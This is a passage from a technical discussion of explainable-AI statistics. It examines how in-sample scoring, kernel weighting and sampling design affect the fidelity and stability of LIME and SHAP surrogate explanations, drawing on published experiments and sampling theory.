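$$V=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\bigl(f(x)-\nu_k\bigr)^2.$$

Here $\nu_k$ is the model's average output when the $k$ top-ranked features keep their actual values and the others vary as they do in the background data. If the ranking is good, the average output approaches the real prediction once a few features are fixed, and $V$ is small.

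Tang and colleagues explained models that predict abalone age, Californian house prices and concrete strength. They ran each explanation 100 times per input and measured the shortest interval containing 95% of the scores. They then made the explanations noisier by giving LIME 10% of the background data instead of all of it, and letting SHAP sample 20% of the feature subsets instead of 80%. The table shows how much wider the intervals became on average, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

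| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.032 (0.026 to 0.039) | 0.0042 (0.0026 to 0.0060) |
| California | 0.094 (0.079 to 0.110) | 0.0010 (0.0006 to 0.0014) |
| Concrete | 0.152 (0.126 to 0.178) | 0.0023 (0.0016 to 0.0032) |

All six differences are positive, so noisier explanations produced more variable scores. But $V$ is in squared units of the model's output, so the sizes of the differences aren't comparable across rows, and without the original widths we can't tell whether an increase of 0.15 is a doubling or a small change. The experiment also doesn't separate scoring noise from fitting variation. In addition, the LIME package uses the background data to set the distribution of its perturbations. If each run draws its own 10%, the neighbourhood changes between runs along with the sample.

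### Why a score on the fitting sample flatters the explanation

Random variation in the fit makes a surrogate's score less predictable, and scoring the surrogate on the same sample used to fit it also makes the score too favourable on average. In the extreme case, the model's outputs are pure noise, unrelated to any of the $p$ features. No surrogate can predict new outputs better than a constant, so the surrogate's true $R^2$ is at most 0.

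Least squares still finds something to fit. Treat the $n$ outputs as a vector with $n$ components. Subtracting their mean leaves $n-1$ independent directions in which the vector can vary, and a linear surrogate can match whatever part of it lies in the $p$ directions spanned by the features. Noise favours no direction, so on average each one holds an equal share of the squared length. The in-sample $R^2$ is the share that the surrogate matches, which gives

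$$\mathbb{E}[R^2]=\frac{p}{n-1}.$$

With $p = 32$ features and $n = 100$ samples, an explanation with no value has an expected $R^2$ of 0.32. With 750 samples, this falls to 0.04. When $p$ reaches $n-1$, the surrogate can reproduce every output exactly, and $R^2$ is 1.

Real surrogates usually capture part of the model's behaviour, and overfitting then inflates the in-sample score on the part they miss. The next table assumes 32 normally distributed features, a best linear surrogate with a true $R^2$ of 0.5, and misfit that behaves like normal noise. It compares the approximate average in-sample score with the average score the same fitted surrogates would get on fresh samples.

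| Fitting samples | In-sample $R^2$ | Fresh-sample $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 750 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The in-sample score falls towards 0.5 as the sample grows, while the fresh-sample score rises towards it. The explanation is improving throughout, so anyone who looks only at in-sample scores would wrongly conclude that larger samples make it worse.

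Let $c/n$ be the average squared difference, over the neighbourhood, between the predictions of the fitted surrogate and the best linear one. Under mean squared error, the fitted surrogate's fresh-sample error is higher than the best surrogate's error by $c/n$, and its in-sample error is lower by about the same amount. In the running example $c$ is $\tfrac{20}{63}\approx0.317$, so with 25 fitting samples the average in-sample error is about 0.076 and the average fresh-sample error is about 0.102, compared with the true minimum of 0.089.

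The gap between the two scores is thus about $2c/n$. The average squared difference between the predictions of two surrogates fitted to independent samples is also about $2c/n$, because each surrogate differs from the best one by $c/n$ on the same measure and their errors are unrelated. Stability is therefore connected to the accuracy of the score here, although the two are separate questions. If the predictions from two runs of unpenalised LIME differ a lot, their in-sample scores are too good by about the average squared difference.

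### Whether misfit acts like noise

The formula $p/(n-1)$ describes noise, but a black-box model has none. If the auditor submits the same loan application twice, the model returns the same probability. The surrogate's misfit at each point, $f(z)-g(z)$, is therefore fixed, and averaging repeated queries doesn't reduce it.

Visani and colleagues nevertheless derive confidence intervals for LIME's coefficients by treating the misfits as independent normal errors with a common variance. This is partly reasonable because LIME chooses the points at random. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, distinguish regression with fixed inputs from regression with new inputs drawn for both fitting and prediction. They prove that moving from fixed to random inputs increases both the bias and the variance of the prediction error. For a deterministic model, random inputs are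 the only source of variance, so scoring the surrogate again at the same points would return the same number.

The running example shows how good the approximation is. Its misfit, $z_2^2-\tfrac13$, averages zero and is uncorrelated with either input, as noise would be. But it depends on $z_2$ and is largest near the edges, where points have the most influence on the slope. The noise formula gives the correct standard error for the slope on $z_1$. For the slope on $z_2$, the true standard error is 25% larger than the formula's, so confidence intervals like those Visani and colleagues use would be too narrow. The fidelity score's optimistic bias is also larger than for noise, with $c=0.317$ instead of $3\times0.0889=0.267$. If the misfit were concentrated in the middle of the square, the formula would err in the other direction.

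The premise fails completely in a second example, where an image has five regions and the model returns 1 if an odd number of them are visible and 0 otherwise. No region has any effect on average, so the best linear surrogate is a constant. If LIME draws 32 masks at random, the average in-sample $R^2$ is about $5/31=0.16$, the same as for noise. But only 32 masks are possible, and if we query each of them once, the least-squares fit is a constant and $R^2$ is exactly 0, which is the target value. Real noise would still give an average of 0.16. The random draw inflates $R^2$ here because it repeats some masks and misses others.

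Two parts of LIME also change the effective value of $p$. The ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients, which makes the fidelity score less inflated. Feature selection makes it more inflated, because the best of 20 irrelevant features fits noise better than one chosen in advance. Counting only the five features in the final explanation therefore understates how closely LIME fitted its sample.

### Two experiments with opposite trends

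Two published experiments varied the number of fitting samples, with opposite effects on fidelity. Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE*, studied PointNet, a network that recognises objects from three-dimensional point clouds. SMILE is a variant of LIME that uses a different measure of distance between the original and each perturbation. To test the effect of sample size, the researchers divided an airplane's 1,024 points into 32 clusters and switched each cluster on or off at random. As the number of perturbations grew, the weighted $R^2$ mostly fell, apart from a rise at 450.

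They explain the fall by saying that more perturbations mean more comparisons between the model and the surrogate, which leads to a higher loss and a lower $R^2$. This can't be right as it stands, because $R^2$ is one minus a ratio of two sums over the same perturbations, and extra comparisons enlarge both sums. The average losses in the same experiment also fluctuated without a clear trend.

Scoring an explanation on the same perturbations used to fit it inflates its fidelity, which can look at first like a better explanation. The paper's formulas compute fidelity over those perturbations, and it describes no separate evaluation sample. With 32 clusters, this inflation alone would give a worthless explanation an $R^2$ of 0.32 at 100 perturbations but only 0.04 at 750.

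However, the score that fell was the *adjusted* $R^2$, which already corrects for this:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}}=1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

Adjusted $R^2$ is exactly 0 for every $n$ when plain $R^2$ equals its noise average, $p/(n-1)$, so under the noise premise adjusted $R^2$ should stay level as $n$ changes. In the results for 1,000 perturbations, the correction lowers the $R^2$ of one version of SMILE from 0.536 to 0.521. With 128 clusters, it lowers the score from 0.286 to 0.181.

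In-sample inflation of $R^2$ could explain the reported fall only if the adjustment was incomplete. That is possible, since misfit isn't quite noise and uneven weights reduce the information in a sample, although the formula as printed applies the weights only to the mean output, not to the squared errors. Chance could also explain the fall. At 450 perturbations, an $R^2$ near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and Ahmadi and colleagues describe no repeated runs for each count. Chance could also explain the rise at 450, which inflation cannot, because inflation declines smoothly with sample size. In-sample inflation is therefore a sound explanation for a fall in unadjusted $R^2$, but it remains unproven for this curve.

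In the SMILE study of language models, weighted $R^2$ was highest at the smallest sample count. If the study scored each surrogate on the same sample used to fit it, the resulting inflation of the scores would also produce this pattern.

Ahmadi and colleagues also tried treating each of the 1,024 points as its own cluster, with 1,000 perturbations. Neither LIME nor SMILE could then identify the important parts of the airplane. An unpenalised regression with more coefficients than samples can usually match every output exactly, so its in-sample $R^2$ would be 1 even though the explanation had visibly failed. Adjusted $R^2$ doesn't help, because $n-p-1$ is negative.

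Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, found the opposite trend. ExpProof is a cryptographic system that lets a bank prove it computed a LIME explanation correctly from its actual model, without revealing the model. Proving each step takes a lot of computation, so the researchers compared the fidelity of several LIME variants that require less, using three income and credit datasets with 14 to 23 features.

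Their fidelity score is the share of points at which the surrogate and the model predict the same class, computed on 1,000 points drawn separately around each input and averaged over 50 inputs. When they increased the fitting sample from 300 to 5,000, fidelity rose for both neural networks and random forests. They attribute the rise to better fitting, which agrees with the theory that a fresh-sample score should rise as the coefficients become more accurate. They also fitted surrogates around the nearest point that the model classifies differently from the input. On two of the datasets, uniform perturbations needed three times as many fitting samples as normally distributed ones to reach the same fidelity.

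The evaluation sample is the same size at both settings, so the change from 300 to 5,000 affects the explanation but not the precision of its score. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. They also differ in data, model and score, and Ahmadi and colleagues had already applied a correction, so the studies don't cleanly demonstrate the theory. A clean test would score the same surrogates on both their fitting samples and fresh samples.

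### Finer regions with a higher $R^2$

The number of features can change as well as the number of samples. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a classifier of scanned documents and tried several ways of dividing a page into regions for LIME to black out. One family of divisions uses the text blocks found by character-recognition software and covers the rest of the page with a grid. Telnoff and colleagues measured consistency as the average rank correlation between the explanations from repeated runs.

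| Grid | Cells in the full grid | $R^2$ | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.328 | 0.843 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 0.244 | 0.763 |
| 20 × 10 | 200 | 0.266 | 0.688 |
| 30 × 10 | 300 | 0.285 | 0.615 |

$R^2$ first falls, then rises from the 10 × 10 grid onwards while the explanations become less consistent. Overfitting would explain this combination. With more regions, the surrogate has more coefficients with which to fit the peculiarities of its sample, so its $R^2$ on that sample rises and its explanation changes more from one sample to the next. A penalty on the coefficients would have limited this, but Telnoff and colleagues did not use one.

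Whether in-sample scoring inflates $R^2$ enough to explain its rise on finer grids depends on the number of perturbations. Telnoff and colleagues varied it from 100 to 8,000 but don't state which number the $R^2$ values come from, or whether they computed them on the fitting sample. If the scores are in-sample and $p$ is the cell count, adjusted $R^2$ for the three finer grids would be 0.16, 0.08 and −0.02 with 1,000 perturbations, so the rise would become a steep fall. With 8,000 it would be 0.23, 0.25 and 0.26, and most of the rise would remain. The first and last grids in the sequence would score the same at about 3,800 perturbations. These figures are rough because the true number of regions includes the text blocks and excludes any cells they cover completely, and the paper doesn't give the totals.

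The study's insertion scores also fell over the same three grids, from 0.389 to 0.304 and then 0.266. The insertion test starts from a blank page and restores regions in order of importance, so a good explanation should quickly recover the model's confidence. A division made by Quickshift, an algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels, had a higher $R^2$ (0.389) than any grid in the table, but the lowest consistency (0.432) and insertion score (0.080) in the whole comparison. However, smaller regions could also lower insertion scores because each one restores less of the page. $R^2$ may have been inflated by scoring explanations on the samples used to fit them, but the paper's results don't establish this.

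### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to score the surrogate on fresh samples from the same neighbourhood. This measures the explanation the user will see, and the usual standard error applies because the surrogate was fixed before the new draw. However, it requires extra calls to the model. For a slow image model, even a fresh sample only as large as the fitting sample would roughly double the time per explanation.

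Anyone who reruns LIME to check its stability already has fresh samples for scoring. If the runs use the same neighbourhood, the surrogate from one can be scored on the perturbations from another without further calls to the model. Ten runs give each surrogate nine independent evaluation samples. S-LIME and BayesLIME adapt the number of perturbations, and GLIME changes how they are drawn. Such methods aim to improve the explanation, so their results still need to be scored on samples that weren't used for fitting.

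Cross-validation avoids extra calls when there is only one run. It divides the sample into, say, five parts, fits the surrogate on four and scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served once for scoring. For least squares or ridge regression with a fixed penalty, leaving out one sample at a time doesn't even require refitting. The error at the omitted point is

$$\frac{f(z_i)-g(z_i)}{1-h_i},$$

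where $g$ is the surrogate fitted to all the samples and $h_i$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the $i$-th output in the surrogate's own prediction at that point. Rosset and Tibshirani use this shortcut in one of their corrections for random inputs.

Cross-validation fits each surrogate to only part of the sample, so its scores are too low when data are scarce. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, five-fold cross-validation with 100 samples would give an average $R^2$ of about 0.14, while a surrogate fitted to all 100 would score 0.25 on fresh samples. With 300 samples the figures are 0.42 and 0.44. The program must also repeat any feature selection inside each fold. If it selects features once, using all the samples, the held-out samples influence the explanation and the score is again too high.

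Adjusted $R^2$ takes only a line of arithmetic, but it depends on the noise premise and on a correct count of the features, including those that LIME considered and discarded. It also estimates the fidelity of the best linear surrogate, while an auditor needs the fidelity of the surrogate that LIME actually returned. Adjusted $R^2$ therefore averages about 0.5 at every sample size in the earlier table, although with 100 samples the returned surrogate would score only 0.25 on fresh samples. With 5,000 equally weighted samples and 32 features, the in-sample, adjusted and fresh-sample scores agree to within 0.01.

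## How distance weighting shrinks the usable sample

LIME's locality kernel gives perturbation samples less weight the farther they are from the instance being explained. If most samples are far away, a few nearby ones carry almost all the weight, and a fidelity score computed from 5,000 samples may be no more precise than one computed from a dozen nearby ones.

### Effective sample size

The weighted mean squared error is $\sum_i w_i\ell_i/\sum_i w_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the squared error at the $i$-th sample. Suppose that the weights are fixed numbers and that the squared errors are independent with the same variance $v$. Each sample then adds $w_i^2v$ to the variance of the upper sum, so the variance of the estimate is

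$$\frac{v\sum_i w_i^2}{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}=\frac{v}{n_{\text{eff}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The *effective sample size* $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same variance. It equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one sample has nearly all the weight. For example, if one sample has a weight of 1 and 99 others each have a weight of 0.01, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 3.9.

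The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the standard error then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Its example is the mean of a standard normal variable restricted to values above 5. If we sample from the whole distribution, we must give zero weight to every value below 5, so only about three of 10 million draws count.

### Five thousand samples in 20 dimensions

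Suppose a table has $d$ numerical columns, scaled so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The software draws every column from a standard normal distribution, the explained input sits at the mean, and a sample at distance $r$ gets the weight $\exp(-r^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The average weight is $(1+2/\sigma^2)^{-d/2}$ and the average squared weight is $(1+4/\sigma^2)^{-d/2}$. In a large sample, therefore,

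$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx\left[\frac{1+4/\sigma^2}{(1+2/\sigma^2)^2}\right]^{d/2}.$$

At width 1 the term in brackets is $\tfrac59$, so adding two columns reduces the effective sample by 44%. At LIME's default width, $0.75\sqrt d$, the reduction is much smaller.

| Columns | Worth of 5,000 samples at width 1 | Default width | Worth of 5,000 samples at default width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,543 | 1.50 | 3,031 |
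| 10 | 265 | 2.37 | 3,501 |
| 20 | 14 | 3.35 | 3,971 |

The usable sample collapses at width 1 because, in many dimensions, most draws land far from the mean. With 20 columns, a typical draw lies about 4.5 from the mean, where its weight is two billionths. A rare draw at distance 2.6 has a weight of about 0.001, so it counts as much as half a million typical ones.

The figure of 14 is a long-run value. A single run of 5,000 draws typically gives an $n_{\text{eff}}$ nearer 28, because it usually misses the very closest samples, which would add most to the sum of squared weights. The formula therefore gives its most reassuring values for runs with no samples from the middle of the neighbourhood.

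Real inputs also don't sit at the mean of the samples, and an unusual applicant has fewer samples nearby. If the explained input lies at distance $\|x\|$ from the mean, the effective sample size is multiplied by a further factor of $\exp\bigl(-4\|x\|^2/((\sigma^2+2)(\sigma^2+4))\bigr)$. For an applicant at the typical distance in 10 columns, the effective sample size at width 1 falls from 265 to 18.

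The default width avoids these problems by giving up most of the locality. With 20 columns, the weighted samples have a standard deviation of 0.92 in each column, compared with 1 for the unweighted samples. The weighted centre lies only 15% of the way from the training mean to the applicant. The underlying problem, which Visani and colleagues describe, is that adding columns makes the nearest and farthest points nearly equally distant, so the kernel gives them nearly the same weight.

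*OptiLIME* (2020), which tunes the kernel width automatically, shows on a one-dimensional example that a small width leaves all but the closest points with almost no influence. According to *Green LIME* (2025), researchers still haven't agreed on how to choose the width.

### Two versions of the kernel

The width also means different things in the paper that introduced LIME and in the software. *lime tabular*, a copy of LIME's module for tabular data, takes the square root of the paper's kernel, which gives $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a mathematical analysis of the default implementation, also includes the factor of 2 in the kernel.

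For the loan applicant with four columns and a width of 1.5, the square root raises the weight at distance 2 from 0.17 to 0.41. In the 20-column example at width 1, it raises the effective size of 5,000 samples from 14 to about 280. The square root also widens the neighbourhood, so the larger effective sample estimates a different target value. A reported kernel width should therefore come with its formula.

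By default, the code also replaces each numerical value with a yes-or-no feature that records whether the value falls in the same quartile as the applicant's. The squared distance is then the number of columns where a sample differs from the applicant. With 20 columns and the default width, the weighting reduces the effective sample size only slightly, from 5,000 to about 4,960.

### What the effective sample size leaves out

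The effective sample size formula uses only the weights, although a score's precision also depends on where the surrogate's errors lie. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) goes through the formula's derivation and lists its approximations. One approximation removes the quantity being averaged, so the formula gives a weighted sample the same effective size for every average, even though the sample can estimate some averages well and others very badly.

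The running example shows how far off the formula can be. If we add eight inputs that the model $z_1+z_2^2$ ignores, and use the normal draws and the paper's kernel at width 1, the weighted neighbourhood has variance $\tfrac13$ in every column. This matches the uniform square, so the best linear surrogate is still $z_1+\tfrac13$, but its true mean squared error is now $\tfrac29$.

The standard error is 7.7% of the weighted average squared error, about what 2,400 equally weighted samples would give. An effective sample size of 265 would suggest 23%. The standard error is smaller than that because the largest squared errors occur far from the centre, where LIME draws many samples and gives each a small weight, so no single sample changes the average much.

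If the surrogate's errors lie close to the explained input, the formula instead overestimates the usable sample size. Suppose a surrogate is wrong only in the innermost 1% of the same neighbourhood, and the score is the share of the neighbourhood where it is wrong. The 5,000 samples are then worth about 41, and the standard error is one and a half times the true score.

In simulations that estimated the mean of a normal distribution, Elvira and colleagues found that the formula for effective sample size can err in both directions. It always overstated the effective size when they drew samples from a distribution with a shifted centre. If the distribution they drew from was somewhat too wide, the true effective size could exceed the number of samples, but the formula can never give a value above that number.

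The formula also does not depend on where the samples lie. Elvira and colleagues point out that $n$ equally weighted copies of a single point have an effective sample size of $n$. Even a sample with the largest possible effective size can miss a rare failure, as 100 equally weighted samples often did with the loan model's jump.

A better error bar for the weighted score uses the squared errors that the auditor has already computed:

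$$\widehat{\text{SE}}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2(\ell_i-\hat L)^2}}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $\hat L$ is the weighted mean squared error. This needs no further calls to the model and takes account of whether the errors fall on heavy or light samples. A small $n_{\text{eff}}$ remains a useful warning, because it means that the error bar itself rests on very few points.

### Surrogates that collapse to a constant

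With too few effective samples, LIME can return an explanation in which no feature matters. Gaudel and colleagues found this in *s-LIME* when they explained a random forest that classifies wines. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero because nearly all the weight fell on the explained input itself, and slopes can't be estimated from a single point.

LIME's code makes this more likely because it includes the explained input as the first sample, with a weight of 1. In the 20-column example at width 1, the other 4,999 weights add up to about 0.085. Including the explained input therefore cuts the effective sample size from 14 to 1.2.

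The ridge penalty then removes what slope remains. For a model that is exactly linear in one feature, with true slope $\beta$, ridge regression on that feature with a penalty of 1 returns

$$\hat\beta=\beta\,\frac{S}{S+1},\qquad S=\sum_i w_i(z_i-\bar z)^2,$$

where $\bar z$ is the weighted mean of the feature. When the weights are ordinary numbers and there are thousands of samples, $S$ is large and the penalty hardly matters. In the 20-column example $S$ is about 0.028, so the surrogate keeps less than 3% of the true slope. Its $R^2$ is about 0.05, although a linear surrogate could have matched the model perfectly.

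Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, identified the same problem for images. LIME removes each region of an image with probability one half and, in their formula, gives the resulting sample a weight of $\exp(-k/\sigma^2)$, where $k$ is the number of removed regions. For an image with 20 regions and a width $\sigma$ of 0.25, a typical sample loses 10 regions and gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a sample that loses only one region gets a weight of about $10^{-7}$.

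They explained 100 ImageNet photographs, each with ten random seeds. At width 0.25, the average overlap between the 20 most important regions in two LIME runs (the number of shared regions divided by the number in either list) was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. With 2,048 samples, LIME's $R^2$ was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. Removing the distance weights made the explanations much more stable. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because a regression with so few effective samples is unstable without it.

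LIME's default width for images is 0.25, but the package uses cosine distance by default, not the distance in this formula. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives the resulting weight as $\exp\bigl(-(1-\sqrt{m/d})^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$ when $m$ of $d$ regions remain. A sample that keeps half its regions then has a weight of 0.25, and 1,000 samples of an image with 20 regions have an effective sample size of about 720. The near-zero $R^2$ found with small widths and Euclidean distance therefore does not apply to every image explanation made with the default settings.

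*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* also shows that as the kernel narrows, with no penalty and every combination of regions included, each region's coefficient approaches the change in output when that region alone is removed. The collapse to a constant therefore requires a penalty as well as tiny weights.

### Drawing samples where the weight is

All these problems arise because LIME draws samples from one distribution and then weights them to represent another. Several methods instead draw directly from the weighted distribution and count every sample equally.

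For LIME's images, the distance weights are easy to build into the sampling itself. Tan and colleagues prove that LIME's weighted problem is equivalent to an unweighted one in which each region stays in place with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, provided the penalty is rescaled to match. They also derive how many samples are enough for accurate coefficients in each version. LIME's count contains the factor $2^{8d}e^{8/\sigma^2}$, where the unweighted version's has only $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, and they conclude that direct sampling converges exponentially faster.

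Both counts are sufficient, but fewer samples may also work, so comparing them doesn't prove that LIME needs exponentially more. Both are also very loose bounds. At width 0.25, the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ alone is about $6\times10^{27}$, yet Tan and colleagues got stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples.

That stability is also somewhat suspect, because runs with identical samples give identical explanations, however little information they contain. At width 0.25, the formula keeps each region with a probability of 0.9999999, so for an image with 20 regions there is a 99.5% chance that all 2,048 samples are the original image. The effective sample size here is 2,048, but the neighbourhood contains almost nothing except the explained input.

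Gaudel and colleagues avoid this by letting the samples vary continuously. For images, s-LIME fades each region partly towards black instead of removing it, by a random amount no larger than the width. For tables, it adds normal noise to the input being explained. As the neighbourhood narrows, the changes shrink instead of disappearing, and for a smooth model the coefficients approach the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature.

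For a logistic regression on data from COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants, s-LIME found all of the features known to be important, while LIME found 52%. The average $R^2$ was 1.00 for s-LIME and 0.42 for LIME, but this comparison is weaker evidence because each method used its own neighbourhood, at the width that suited it best. For a random forest on the same data, both methods scored 0.30. A forest's output is flat almost everywhere, so a very narrow neighbourhood gives a zero gradient. s-LIME doesn't work for text because a word can't be partly removed.

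### LEMON's tests in rising dimension

LEMON, which Collaris and colleagues published in 2023, draws samples directly from a kernel centred on the explained input. It picks a random direction by scaling a normally distributed vector to length 1. It then picks a distance $r$ with probability proportional to $K(r)\,r^{d-1}$, where $K$ is the kernel. The factor $r^{d-1}$ accounts for the volume of a thin shell of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions. A normal kernel has no outer limit, so LEMON cuts it off at the radius that contains 99.9% of the samples.

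Collaris and colleagues tested LIME in increasing numbers of dimensions using two artificial classifiers, one returning "true" inside a box and the other inside a sphere. They explained the input $(1,0,0,\dots)$, which lay on the boundary, where only the first feature should matter. This let them compare the surrogate's coefficients directly with the ideal ones, without estimating a score from samples. With kernel widths from 0.1 to 0.4, LIME's coefficients were already badly wrong at 10 to 20 dimensions, and at 15 many irrelevant features received weight. LEMON's coefficients stayed close to the ideal throughout.

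They then explained every row of three real datasets, with 9, 13 and 32 columns, using three kinds of model and six kernel widths. They scored each surrogate by its RMSE on 50,000 new samples drawn directly from the neighbourhood. LEMON had the lower error in all 54 combinations, by 50.8% on average.

Small effective samples explain only part of that gain. Averaging the published results by width gives the following reductions.

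| Kernel width | Average reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 1.0 | 27% |
| LIME's default (2.3 to 4.2) | 60% |
| 4.0 | 72% |

The largest gains come at the largest widths, even though LIME has plenty of effective samples there, probably because the two methods use different neighbourhoods. LIME's weighted samples can never spread much wider than its original draws, so at width 4 their standard deviation in each column is just under 1, while LEMON's is close to 4. The 50,000 scoring samples follow LEMON's distribution, so LIME's surrogate has to predict far outside the region it was fitted to. Collaris and colleagues themselves call such widths unrealistic, since most of the scoring samples then lie far from any real data.

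At width 1 the two neighbourhoods are more alike, and the gain rises as the effective sample size falls. The gain is 10% with 9 columns, 15% with 13 and 55% with 32. For an input at the mean, 5,000 LIME samples would give effective sample sizes of about 1,370, 770 and 50 respectively.

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), Shrestha, Dubey and Liu repeated the comparison with two more datasets and found that LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's. On the original datasets, their scores for naive Bayes models and random forests match the earlier ones to within 0.001. The scores for neural networks differ more. With 32 columns and the default width, LIME's error is 0.985, compared with 0.781 earlier. This gap probably comes from the newly trained network, since measurement error is unlikely to be that large with 50,000 scoring samples.

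They also replaced LEMON's linear surrogate with one built from straight segments that can bend at chosen values of a feature. This lowered the error by a further 32% on average. The sampling method is the same, so the extra gain comes from the form of the surrogate. However, for the neural network with 32 columns, at the default width, the error rose from 0.228 to 0.287.

### Better surrogates and more precise scores

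Direct sampling can improve the surrogate, the measurement of its score, or both, depending on which sample it replaces. LEMON's experiment changed only the fitting sample. Both methods' surrogates were evaluated on 50,000 equally weighted samples, so LEMON's lower RMSE reflects better surrogates for that neighbourhood, not more precise scoring.

An auditor could instead keep LIME's explanation but score it on directly drawn samples. This doesn't improve the explanation, but in the 10-column running example it lowers the standard error of the score from 7.7% to 5.3% of the true value, with 5,000 model calls either way. For the surrogate that fails only in the innermost 1%, the standard error falls from 156% to 14%. With weighting, reaching an effective sample size of 5,000 would take about 95,000 calls in 10 columns and 1.8 million in 20.

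Direct draws keep the same target value only if they follow the product of LIME's sampling distribution and the kernel, whereas LEMON uses the kernel alone. In the worked example, this product is a normal distribution with variance $1/(1+2/\sigma^2)$ in each column, so sampling from it is no harder than before.

Where no such formula exists, the auditor can draw samples LIME's way and keep each one with a probability equal to its weight. The weight depends only on distance, so the software can discard rejected samples before calling the model. At width 1, keeping 5,000 samples takes about 1.2 million draws in 10 columns, which is practical because generating random numbers takes very little compute. In 20 columns it takes about 300 million draws, so drawing from the product directly is the better choice. Neither method determines how wide the neighbourhood should be or how evenly the samples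 fill it.

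## What uniform sampling means and what even spread gains

"Uniform" can describe how a program draws points or where the points end up. In uniform drawing, every part of the neighbourhood is equally likely to receive the next point. In uniform placement, or *even spread*, the finished set has no large gaps or clumps. Drawing points uniformly and independently doesn't give even spread.

If we divide the range of $z_2$ in the running example into ten equal slices and draw ten points uniformly at random, an average of 3.5 slices stay empty. All ten slices get a point only 0.04% of the time. The four-row sample that gave an $R^2$ of 0.954 was also drawn uniformly, and its points clumped together.

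If we instead put one point at the middle of each slice ($z_2=\pm0.1,\pm0.3,\dots,\pm0.9$), the estimated mean squared error is 0.0845, which is 0.0044 below the true value of 0.0889. Ten random draws have a standard error of 0.030, about seven times as large, and random sampling would need about 470 points to bring that down to 0.0044.

### Discrepancy and the Koksma-Hlawka inequality

Discrepancy puts a number on even spread. Rescale the neighbourhood so that each of the $d$ features runs from 0 to 1, and take any box with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at $t$. If the points are evenly spread, the share of points inside the box is close to its volume. The *star discrepancy* is the largest gap between the two over all such boxes:

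$$D^*=\sup_{t}\left|\frac{\#\{i:u_i\in[0,t)\}}{n}-t_1t_2\cdots t_d\right|.$$

Ten midpoints on a line have a discrepancy of 0.05. Ten random points average about 0.26.

The Koksma-Hlawka inequality connects discrepancy to the error of an average. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, describe it as the standard error analysis for evenly spread points. In words, the error is at most the variation of the function times the discrepancy of the points. For a fidelity score that averages the squared error $\ell$, this means

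$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(u_i)-\int_{[0,1]^d}\ell(u)\,du\right|\le V(\ell)\,D^*.$$

With one feature, $V$ is the total of the rises and falls of $\ell$ across the range. With several features, it is the Hardy-Krause variation, which also includes similar totals for features changing together. In the running example, $\ell$ falls from $\tfrac49$ to 0, rises to $\tfrac19$ in the middle, falls to 0 and rises to $\tfrac49$, so $V=\tfrac{10}{9}$. For the ten midpoints, the inequality guarantees that the error is at most 0.056, which is nearly 13 times the actual error.

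We can compute the discrepancy before calling the model. But $V$ depends on the model and the surrogate everywhere in the neighbourhood, so it is unknown for a black box. The inequality explains why even spread helps, but it doesn't give an auditor an error bar.

### Stratified, Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling

Stratified sampling goes as follows.

1. Divide the neighbourhood into cells that don't overlap, and work out the probability $w_j$ of each cell.
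2. Draw $n_j$ random points inside cell $j$.
3. Average the squared errors within each cell, and add up the cell averages with the weights $w_j$.

The variance of $\ell$ has a part within cells and a part between cells. If each cell gets samples in proportion to its probability, only the part within cells contributes to the estimate's error. With ten slices along $z_2$, three quarters of the variance lies between slices, so one random point per slice halves the standard error, from 0.030 to 0.015. Neyman allocation, which Mitchell and colleagues mention, instead gives more samples to cells where the function varies more, and the weights $w_j$ keep the target value unchanged.

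The number of cells limits this method. Even with only two slices per feature, 20 columns make about a million cells.

Latin hypercube sampling instead slices each feature separately.

1. Cut every feature's range into $n$ slices of equal probability.
2. For each feature, shuffle the numbers 1 to $n$.
3. Give point $i$ the $i$-th slice number from each shuffled list, and place it at random within those slices.

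Every slice of every feature then contains exactly one point, however many features there are. But the shuffling leaves combinations of features to chance.

Sobol sequences also balance many of the combinations. *Neural Low-Discrepancy Sequences* (Van Huffel, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes their construction, which works on binary digits.

1. Write the point's number in binary. Point 3, for example, is 11.
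2. For each feature, look up a fixed list of binary fractions called direction numbers, one for each binary digit.
3. Take the direction numbers for the digits that are 1, and combine them place by place, writing a 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1.
4. Read the result as a binary fraction between 0 and 1, which is the point's coordinate for that feature.

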